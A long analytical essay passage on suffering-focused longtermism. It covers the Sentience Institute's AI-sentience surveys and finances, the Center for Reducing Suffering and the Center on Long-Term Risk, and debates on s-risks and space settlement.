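Jacy Anthis distinguishes population risks, which could reduce the number of beings in the future, from quality risks, which could make their lives worse. Suffering-focused and other longtermists both care about quality risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that digital minds have 20 units of happiness and 60 of suffering if people ignore their interests, and 90 and 5 if people take them into account. Raising the chance of the second outcome by one percentage point is worth 0.55 if only suffering counts (0.01 × 55) and 1.25 on a symmetric view, which also counts the added happiness (0.01 × (55 + 70)). But a society that cared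 about digital minds might also decide to create trillions of happy ones, and the two groups disagree about how much good that would do.

Anthis's essay *The Future Might Not Be So Great* moves the Sentience Institute closer to the suffering-focused side. The institute (2022) described it as the start of a "cautious longtermism". The essay reviews arguments about the value of the long-term future and suggests that this value is not highly positive. Anthis therefore wants humanity to make sure its future is worth living in before it settles the universe, a goal people can share without giving suffering extra weight.

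The same thinking gives animal research a longtermist purpose. In late 2022 the institute was preparing an essay on two ways animal farming might end. People might reject it on moral grounds, which could set a precedent for how they treat other beings. Or cheap substitutes might replace meat, which could bring moral progress sooner, before some powerful technology or institution permanently fixes society's values. Advocates who only want to end animal farming can support whichever is faster, but longtermists also have to consider what moral lessons people would take from each.

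### Would it happen anyway, and would it last?

Richer, better-informed future people might extend moral concern to digital minds even without the Sentience Institute's work. Later generations might also undo whatever today's advocates achieve. Effective Thesis' *Moral circle expansion*, a guide for students choosing research topics, leaves open both how easily the moral circle expands and how long changes last.

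Invented numbers can illustrate how much these doubts matter. Suppose a campaign would secure inclusion in 1% of the futures that would otherwise exclude digital minds. If 50% of all futures would exclude them, the campaign raises the chance of inclusion by 0.5 percentage points. If only 10% would, it raises the chance by 0.1 points. If later generations then have a 75% chance of undoing the change, the gains shrink to 0.125 and 0.025 points. With enough beings at stake, even the smallest gain could justify the work, but nobody knows the true values.

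The institute's best reply is that values may become fixed within decades. Moral progress that would have come in two centuries would then be too late, and the concern people feel when values are locked in would matter a great deal. This argument is reasonable if lock-in is likely soon but weak otherwise.

The institute's studies give mixed evidence on whether advocates can widen the moral circle. In one experiment, encouraging people to take the perspective of a farmed pig or an artificial entity had no overall effect on their moral attitudes. In another, with 1,520 participants, reading about current farming practices raised opposition to animal farming by about a sixth of a standard deviation, but reading about welfare reforms had no significant effect. A review of earlier research found that changing policy and reframing issues worked better than trying to persuade people directly.

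Expressed concern may also have little effect. In the institute's 2021 survey on animals and food, 49 percent of Americans supported a ban on slaughterhouses and 75 percent felt uncomfortable about the animal farming industry. Yet in its 2024 AI survey, 90 percent of a nationally representative sample described themselves as meat-eaters.

Some people may also base their moral concern on the wrong features. In a 2024 paper, the institute varied 11 features of imaginary AI systems and found that a physical body and helpful behavior toward others increased moral concern the most. A suffering program on a server has no body, and such programs could be the most numerous digital minds. People may also care about a being but misunderstand its interests. That would harm the being in the near term, though it may matter less in the long run if later generations correct the mistake.

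Suffering-focused donors have another reason to hesitate. Anyone who cares about digital minds can be threatened with harm to those minds, and the more widely people share that concern, the more a threatener could gain.

### What the institute tells different readers

The Sentience Institute's donation page on Every.org presents moral circle expansion as a way to prevent suffering "now and in the far future". "Now" suits animal donors, "the far future" suits longtermists, and the emphasis on suffering suits people with suffering-focused views. The page describes farmed animals and artificial sentience as two particularly important areas and does not use the word "longtermist".

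On the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers know longtermist vocabulary, the Sentience Institute described its work in 2022 as "longtermist research on social and technological change, particularly moral circle expansion". It did not give preventing suffering as its aim. On the institute's website, *2021 End of Year Summary* (Ladak, 2021) described the work as "big-picture, longtermist research on moral circle expansion". The institute's donation page refers to the best future for all sentient beings, which could include happiness as well as relief from pain.

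These descriptions don't contradict each other. The donor page is misleading mainly about proportions. Someone who gives there might expect animals and AI to receive similar attention, but the institute has concentrated on digital minds since 2022. It does accept gifts restricted to factory farming, and in 2022 it promised to do its best to ensure that they increased its research on that subject. Without such a promise, a charity that receives $10,000 for animal work could move $10,000 of its general funds elsewhere, and the donor would in effect have paid for something else.

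Recent descriptions of the institute have dropped its original theme. Jacy Anthis calls it a "nonprofit research lab studying digital minds" in his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), without mentioning animals or the moral circle. That description would make sense to computer scientists, who have become another of the institute's audiences.

### The survey on AI and sentience

The institute's best-known research is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults' views on AI systems and how people should treat them. Respondents mostly rate how much they agree with statements, and the published percentages leave out those who answer "no opinion". Some questions instead ask for a guess, such as how many years it will take until AI systems are sentient.

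The first wave, in 2021, found that 75 percent of respondents agreed that sentient AI systems would deserve respect and 48 percent that they would deserve a place in the moral circle. Predictions by the institute's researchers and by users of the forecasting site Metaculus were too low on 18 questions about moral concern and too high on six. People who cared more about animals and the environment also tended to care more about sentient AI. This fits the idea that concern spreads but does not show that one kind of concern causes the other.

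The institute ran the survey again in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and added a supplement on AI safety. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) combines the three datasets, which cover about 3,500 people. Moral concern for AI rose after 2021, and people became more likely to see minds in machines and to fear harm from them. In 2023 the median respondent expected sentient AI within five years. About 20 percent thought some AI systems were already sentient, and 10 percent thought ChatGPT was. Sixty-eight percent agreed that people must not cause language models unnecessary suffering if the models become able to suffer, but only 39 percent supported a bill of rights for sentient AI.

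Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in 2024. The surveys have a margin of error of about three points, so either increase might be partly due to chance, but the overall rise is probably real. However, the 2023 supplement put support at 69 percent, seven points above that year's main survey, so the survey in which a question appears can shift the answer about as much as three years of change.

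A ban on sentient AI would prevent all digital suffering, which suits suffering-focused donors, but it would also rule out happy digital minds. Support for a ban is also weak evidence of moral concern, because people may want one out of fear for themselves.

For the 2024 wave, the institute questioned 1,099 people recruited to match the population, mainly through the polling company Ipsos, and 1,510 from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports significant differences between the two groups on 82 percent of the questions.

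| | Nationally representative sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Believe sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Believe it does not yet exist | 45% | 64% |
| Believe sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |
| Have had a conversation with an AI system | 29% | 64% |

The Prolific participants knew AI better and showed less concern for it. They were also more educated and more liberal, but differences like these explained only about 4 percent of the gap in moral concern, so researchers cannot simply adjust Prolific results to match the country. Many studies of attitudes to digital minds use Prolific, including the institute's own 2022 paper on what predicts concern for AI, which surveyed 300 people. That paper compared people with one another and did not estimate national opinion, so its findings may hold up better than a poll's.

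Pauketat and colleagues warn readers to be cautious about trends between waves. The institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025.

### Money and staff

The institute's early grants came from both animal advocacy and longtermist funders. According to the EA Forum's *Sentience Institute* entry, the institute had received $80,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and $50,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by July 2022. Leo, who edited the entry, traced the $80,000 to the Animal Welfare Fund's 2017 and 2018 grants and the $50,000 to a 2022 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is longtermist. With EAF's seed grant, these total $190,000. The institute's revenue from 2018 to 2022 exceeded $1 million, so most of its money must have come from other donors.

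The institute's year-end appeals reported spending of $109,825 in 2021, $154,362 in 2022 and $227,762 in 2023, but these totals ran only to about November of each year. The full-year figures below come from its tax returns, as reproduced in Siviq's *Sentience Institute Inc*.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $184,785 | $188,418 | $35,930 |
| 2019 | $311,462 | $192,618 | $154,634 |
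| 2020 | $137,812 | $94,613 | $197,833 |
| 2021 | $215,039 | $121,561 | $339,739 |
| 2022 | $210,779 | $171,641 | $310,867 |
| 2023 | $188,945 | $264,043 | $349,145 |
| 2024 | $53,363 | $164,090 | $378,582 |

In 2021 the Sentience Institute called itself "highly funding-constrained". That year it could afford to hire only one of the 123 people who applied for a research post. It said its work fell outside the scope of many funders because it combined animal farming, AI, social change and longtermism. In reply to a comment, its staff added that the approach was not well established among either longtermists or animal advocates. An animal funder can usually find a charity that helps more chickens this year, and a longtermist funder can find one that works directly on AI safety. The institute is therefore the best choice only for someone who accepts the link between animal advocacy and longtermism.

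This constraint looks less severe in the institute's accounts, which show that it had enough cash in hand to hire a second person. It ended 2021 with assets worth almost three years of spending, and it estimated that another researcher would cost about $60,000 a year. It may have held back because a small charity with irregular income needs reserves before it can offer a lasting job, or because some of the money was restricted.

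Donations to the institute in 2023 were about $189,000, almost the same as in 2022, although it had expected much less after FTX collapsed in November 2022. They did not fall until 2024, when they dropped to $46,641. Anthis (2024) wrote in *2024 End of Year Summary* that the focus on research had left little time for fundraising. But the collapse seemed to weaken the institute's efforts to bring others together. In July 2022 it had started a regular call for organizations interested in digital minds, including CLR, the Center for Reducing Suffering and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2023 it was reconsidering the calls because interest had declined.

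The institute spent about $111,000 more than it took in during 2024, but its assets grew because its investments gained $140,164. That is a return of about 40 percent on what it held at the start of the year, so the holdings are probably volatile. If they keep their value, they could cover annual deficits like 2024's for more than three years.

The institute's staff is very small. Salaries and work outside the United States cost about $135,500 in 2024, enough for roughly two researchers by the institute's own estimate. Its four directors, including both founders, were unpaid that year. Janet Pauketat and Ali Ladak, who wrote up the 2024 survey with Jacy Anthis, do much of the research. Anthis also has a visiting post at Stanford and has done research for OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, according to his website. Those ties are relevant because the institute asks the public whether it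 trusts AI companies.

The institute publishes a lot for its size. In 2025 its researchers published work on trust and AI regulation and compared how people see 14 kinds of AI system and 12 other entities. According to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), they also interviewed heavy users of ChatGPT and of the companion app Replika. The animal survey, which began in 2017, continued, and a study in Japan looked at whether the way people treat robots affects how they treat others.

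Work on digital minds is less neglected than it was in 2021. *Digital Minds in 2025* lists the Digital Sentience Consortium, which Macroscopic joined, and a new program on AI cognition at Rethink Priorities. In January 2026, the Sentience Institute thanked its donors without naming them and did not say how much it had spent in 2025.

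## Did working on shared aims change either side?

In December 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) expected its arrangement with Nick Beckstead to bring s-risks into the most popular writing on effective altruism. It already saw signs of this in the job board of the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and in edits to the article "The Long-Term Future". But EAF described these as earlier edits, so they may predate the guidelines, and it had an interest in showing results. There is better evidence from later years, some of which can be traced to people who were arguing openly for suffering-focused ethics.

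### What other longtermists took up

80,000 Hours wrote in its September 2022 profile *'S-risks'* that reducing s-risks could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knew of fewer good openings in this area than in its top priorities. It thought fewer than 50 people in the world worked explicitly on s-risks. It also guessed that futures worse than extinction were much less likely than extinction, which was part of its reason for concentrating on extinction.

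The profile relies heavily on suffering-focused authors. 80,000 Hours took its classification of s-risks from the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded in 2020:

- Agential s-risks come from actors who want to cause harm, who hate or disregard other groups, or who end up in destructive conflicts.
- Incidental s-risks are side effects of something else, as suffering on factory farms is a side effect of producing cheap meat.
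- Natural s-risks involve no agent at all, such as wild animal suffering on many planets.

In its profile, 80,000 Hours named CRS and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) as the key organizations, and Baumann wrote three of the seven items on the reading list. 80,000 Hours also wrote that only some AI safety work, such as cooperative AI, bears directly on s-risks, which is close to CLR's own view. These details document both organizations' influence on the profile. It is only plausible that the 2019 guidelines influenced it too. 80,000 Hours had endorsed Beckstead's version, and the profile does what he asked of longtermists, but it appeared three years later.

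S-risks have remained a minor subject at 80,000 Hours. By autumn 2026, it listed them among six "emerging priorities", below core problems such as loss of control over AI and engineered pandemics. Only 11 items in its archive had the s-risks label, compared with 142 for existential risk. Nine of the 11 were podcast episodes. The label is applied loosely, since one of those episodes was about feeding everyone through a nuclear winter. Two of the 11 items dated from before 2020 and three from 2026, which is too few to show a trend.

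Effective Thesis' *Preventing S-risks* suggests s-risk prevention to students looking for a thesis topic. Its warning that technology could concentrate power among those who develop and control it closely resembles a sentence in the 80,000 Hours profile. One probably drew on the other, so together they are little more evidence of interest than either would be alone.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, published in 2020, counts a dystopia that humanity can never escape as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and permanent collapse. Torges told Knutsson that EAF commented on the book before publication. It is not known whether EAF's comments changed the book, and Bostrom's definition already covered such dystopias. Ord estimated the chance of catastrophe from each source, from asteroids to AI, but did not separate empty futures from those full of suffering.

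William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) has one chapter on whether it is good to create happy people and another on whether the future will be good or bad. He concluded with mild optimism, partly because people often pursue good things for their own sake but rarely pursue bad things that way. Both chapters fit Beckstead's request that authors state their assumptions openly, and MacAskill was one of the four individuals who endorsed that request. But a moral philosopher writing a long book about the future would probably have discussed these questions without the request.

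In 2025 MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought went further with *Better Futures*, a series of essays arguing that improving the future if humanity survives may matter more than making survival more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 75 percent chance of surviving and that its future would be worth, on average, 20 out of a possible 100 if it does. Making survival certain would add 5 points (0.25 × 20), while raising the future's value to 100 would add 60 (0.75 × 80).

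This resembles what suffering-focused longtermists had been asking for, but the two sides agree only in part. Most of those 60 points might consist of happiness and achievement that a merely decent future would lack. To someone who cares only about suffering, a contented but unambitious civilization is not a catastrophe, and filling it with bliss adds nothing. The two sides agree on the part of the 60 points that comes from preventing misery. There is also no documented link between the series and CLR or EAF. Mia Taylor, CLR's former research leader, joined Forethought, but only after the series had started to come out.

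Aims that suffering-focused longtermists share with others have gained wider acceptance than s-risks as a named cause. 80,000 Hours now treats extreme concentration of power as a core problem and the moral status of digital minds as an emerging one. In 2020, Baumann and David Althaus had already warned about malevolent rulers. But rapid progress in AI gave everyone new reasons to worry about both problems, so it is clearer that the suffering-focused organizations were early than that they caused the change.

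### The Center for Reducing Suffering

CRS began the same year EAF's research institute took the name CLR. In December 2019, a commenter on EAF's plans had mentioned talk of a separate organization that would emphasize suffering-focused views. CRS does not cite the guidelines as a reason for its founding. In its *2020 End-of-Year Fundraiser*, it told donors that its open-ended research on how best to reduce suffering filled "an important gap".

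The Center for Reducing Suffering's (CRS) *Strategic Plan* says that research on the long-term future deals mainly with existential risk and AI safety. CRS thinks that the suffering-focused perspective deserves priority in its own right and has often been neglected, though a footnote lists some of CLR's work among the exceptions. CRS studies suffering-focused ethics, s-risks and how to choose between causes. It takes no position on how best to influence advanced AI because nobody knows when or in what form such systems will arrive. It also wants to build a movement that will be better placed to reduce suffering decades from now, an approach it compares to investing money to give away later.

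The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) also favors cooperation. In *About us*, it argues that escalating conflict is one way the worst futures might come about, so people who want to prevent them should avoid hostility. Because virtually everyone wants to avoid such outcomes, CRS sees much to gain from working with people who have other main priorities. EAF makes the same argument for working on shared aims, but it advised authors to say less about their moral views, while CRS puts its own first in its publications.

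CRS has published a lot on small budgets, as the sums in its yearly reports and appeals show.

| Year | Money | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Sought £60,000 | Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* |
| 2021 | Spent £81,477 | Essays by Teo Ajantaival on moral views that recognize no independent positive value |
| 2022 | Spent £101,866 | Vinding's *Reasoned Politics* and Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* |
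| 2023 | Sought $100,000 | Audiobook of *Avoiding the Worst* and the end of Ajantaival's series |
| 2024 | Sought $150,000 | Ajantaival's essays as a book and a first fellowship on s-risks |
| 2025 | Sought $200,000 | A weekly newsletter and a second round of the fellowship |

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) spends nearly all its money on people. It spent £77,967 of the 2021 total on salaries, including four paid internships (Center for Reducing Suffering's *2021 year in review and our plans for 2022* (2022)). Donations more than doubled the next year, to £171,067, and CRS saved about £70,600 of its funds for 2023 (Center for Reducing Suffering's *Year in Review 2022* (2023)). By late 2025 it had seven people, equivalent to about five full-time employees, and its budget had usually been around $125,000 a year. When a reader on the EA Forum asked how that was possible, a co-founder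 replied that several people worked part-time, pay was moderate and the co-founder took no regular salary. CRS expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026 (Center for Reducing Suffering (2025)).

In *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) told supporters, as it had in 2021, that all its money came from individual donors. It also states that donations do not influence its aims (Center for Reducing Suffering). That independence is easier to maintain without a dominant institutional funder, but a few rich individuals can have as much influence as a foundation, and CRS does not name its donors.

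Other effective altruists have not shut CRS out. 80,000 Hours added Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* to its s-risks page in 2023 (Center for Reducing Suffering). In 2024, CRS handed out 250 copies of the book at a large effective altruism conference in London and more than 100 books at one in the Nordic countries (Center for Reducing Suffering). EAF had feared that mistrust would keep suffering-focused people out of the best networks, but frank, cooperative authors seem to have kept access to at least some of them.

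Readers may still respond better to s-risks than to the underlying ethics. The announcement of Baumann's book got 293 points on the EA Forum, compared with 105 for Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering*). The forum was busier in 2022 than in 2020, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they fit EAF's view that effective altruists engage more with practical risks than with moral theory. CRS has moved a little in the same direction, planning more practical themes, more accessible content and more community building for 2025.

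The Center for Reducing Suffering doesn't claim to have won the moral argument. In a recent discussion excerpted in its *Essay contest*, it called suffering-focused ethics "relatively peripheral" in both academic ethics and public debate, and complained that philosophers often dismiss negative utilitarianism too quickly.

### Open criticism of survival and settlement

Knutsson, who had accused EAF and others of suppressing ideas, wrote an account of his own moral view that CRS published in 2023. The next year he wrote an introduction to suffering-focused ethics with Vinding. His 2025 article in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* compares extinction and the loss of possible future happiness with s-risks and disasters in individual lives, without assuming any particular moral theory. He concludes that people should take only those measures against extinction that also reduce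 s-risks and personal disasters, or at least do not increase them.

This rule would exclude nearly every project that only prevents extinction, since survival always brings some risk of terrible suffering. Suppose that, on a symmetric view, a flourishing future is worth +99, a conflict-ridden one −40 and extinction 0, and that survival leads to flourishing nine times out of ten and to conflict otherwise. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is then worth +0.85, but it also raises the chance of a conflict-ridden future by a tenth of a point. A symmetric longtermist would accept a project that did this, but Knutsson would reject it unless it also made conflict less likely by at least that amount, for example by slowing an arms race as well as preventing a deadly accident.

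Caleb Peppiatt wrote *The Case Against the Stars*, published in 2026, during a research internship at CRS, though he says the opinions are his own. He considers several ways in which settling space could multiply suffering: factory farms on new planets, evolution starting again on worlds that people seed with life, dictatorships and wars in distant colonies, and vast numbers of digital minds. He then argues that one should not take an action now if it meets four conditions:

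- It is effectively irreversible.
- It has a real chance of causing a catastrophe.
- Nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions.
- Waiting would not give up comparable benefits.

Peppiatt thinks that starting self-sufficient colonies and sending microbes to other planets both meet all four conditions. He aims the argument at longtermists who want to settle space and tries to show that it holds even if they keep nearly all their assumptions.

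The fourth condition is the hardest to establish. Galaxies are drifting out of reach, but a century's delay would lose only a tiny share of them. The larger worry is that humanity might die out while it waits on one planet. Using the values above, suppose that settling space now has an 80 percent chance of leading to flourishing and a 20 percent chance of leading to conflict, and that waiting for safeguards improves the odds to 95 and 5. Settling now is worth 71 and waiting is worth 92, so a symmetric longtermist should wait unless the delay adds more than about 23 percentage points of extinction risk. The example assumes that waiting produces safeguards and that no rival goes first. Anyone who doubts either assumption could accept Peppiatt's list of dangers and still favor going soon.

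Neither Knutsson nor Peppiatt wrote as EAF had advised. Both openly questioned goals that many longtermists value, as CRS does with its essay contest on space expansion and future suffering. But both also addressed readers who do not share suffering-focused ethics, so they had not given up on common ground. A recent EA Forum essay, *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, also starts from the problem that reducing s-risks can seem a priority only for people with suffering-focused views and may not motivate others.

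### Did the shared approach bring money and allies?

CLR's planned income for 2023 was about 20 times what CRS spent in 2022. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, neither of them suffering-focused, together gave EAF and CLR more than $2 million. No funder of this kind is known to have supported CRS. There are research ties too. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein wrote a paper on decision theory with MacAskill, Carl Shulman and Aron Vallinder. The 21 AI researchers who came to EAF's Bay Area workshop in 2019 might have stayed away from one on negative utilitarianism.

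But CLR's largest supporter was Macroscopic, which shared its moral views and would probably have funded a more outspoken CLR too. The cryptocurrency windfall that made this support possible was unrelated to how anyone wrote about the future. CRS's budget is also small partly because it has relied on individual donors. In 2025 it was still exploring whether to apply for outside funding.

CLR moved into AI just before funding for AI safety grew rapidly, while CRS chose not to concentrate on AI. The gap between their budgets may therefore reflect what they work on more than how openly they state their views. Within about two years CLR also changed its name, city and main donors, so nobody can say how much difference each change made. Two small organizations are too few for a good comparison, and no third group moved into AI while still arguing loudly for suffering-focused ethics.

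### Did it thin out the moral argument?

EAF chose to do less public moral advocacy, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) kept to that choice. None of the 46 grants that CLR lists for its fund went mainly to making the case for suffering-focused ethics. The closest was a £9,060 grant in 2022 for two months of research on what moral uncertainty implies for prioritizing s-risks. CLR's donation page now mentions neither suffering nor s-risks, and for part of 2025 its research was led by someone who did not hold suffering-focused views. People who joined CLR through its AI work might therefore never have had to consider the moral view behind it.

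The change was gradual, however. In its appeal for 2021, well after the guidelines, CLR still described its mission as doing "the most good in terms of reducing suffering" (Center on Long-Term Risk's *Fundraiser 2020* (2020)). Jesse Clifton resigned in 2025 because he doubted that anyone can predict the effects of reducing s-risks, a doubt that would apply equally to an outspoken organization.

Open argument for suffering-focused ethics has continued elsewhere. Vinding, Baumann and Ajantaival have produced six books since EAF adopted its guidelines in 2019 (Center for Reducing Suffering). The main effect of CLR's choice was that the argument reached fewer people. With a budget in the millions and friends in the AI companies, CLR could have made the moral case to people who will never read a book from CRS.

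One test would be to repeat the survey of effective altruists' values that EAF's fund paid for in 2018. If the share who give suffering priority has fallen since then while interest in s-risks has grown, that would support the complaint that shared aims weakened the moral argument. But new people have joined since 2018, many because of AI, and they could have changed that share without anyone changing their mind.

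### Do the two groups divide the work?

CLR works on AI, and CRS works on ethics and broad questions about priorities, as 80,000 Hours describes them. Some people have also been involved with both. Baumann helps decide which grants CLR's fund makes. Brian Tomasik, whose essays shaped CLR's early thinking, managed the same fund until about the end of 2021 and has advised CRS. In December 2021 the fund gave $7,000 toward the education of Winston Oswald-Drummond, whom CRS had hired that year. It has also funded research close to CRS's interests, including $7,000 for Asher Soryl to study the ethics of spreading life to other planets, which is one of Peppiatt's main worries.

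The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) gives the essay on malevolent people as an example of an idea that others might take up, but says it can claim only part of the credit, since Althaus was at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Suffering-focused authors made the argument, and CLR and Macroscopic had the money to act on it.

There is no record that the two organizations agreed on such a division, and their funding does not look planned. None of the fund's 46 grants went to CRS as an organization. Three recipients are anonymous, but their grants paid for university courses and a period of career reflection. Baumann's seat on the panel may partly explain why CRS received none, because a grant to CRS would be a conflict of interest. Macroscopic has no such obstacle, and it has asked job applicants to share the values that CRS promotes. Yet the EA Forum entry on Macroscopic does not name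 CRS among past grantees. The entry reports roughly $30 million in grants for 2025, which is about 240 times CRS's usual annual budget.
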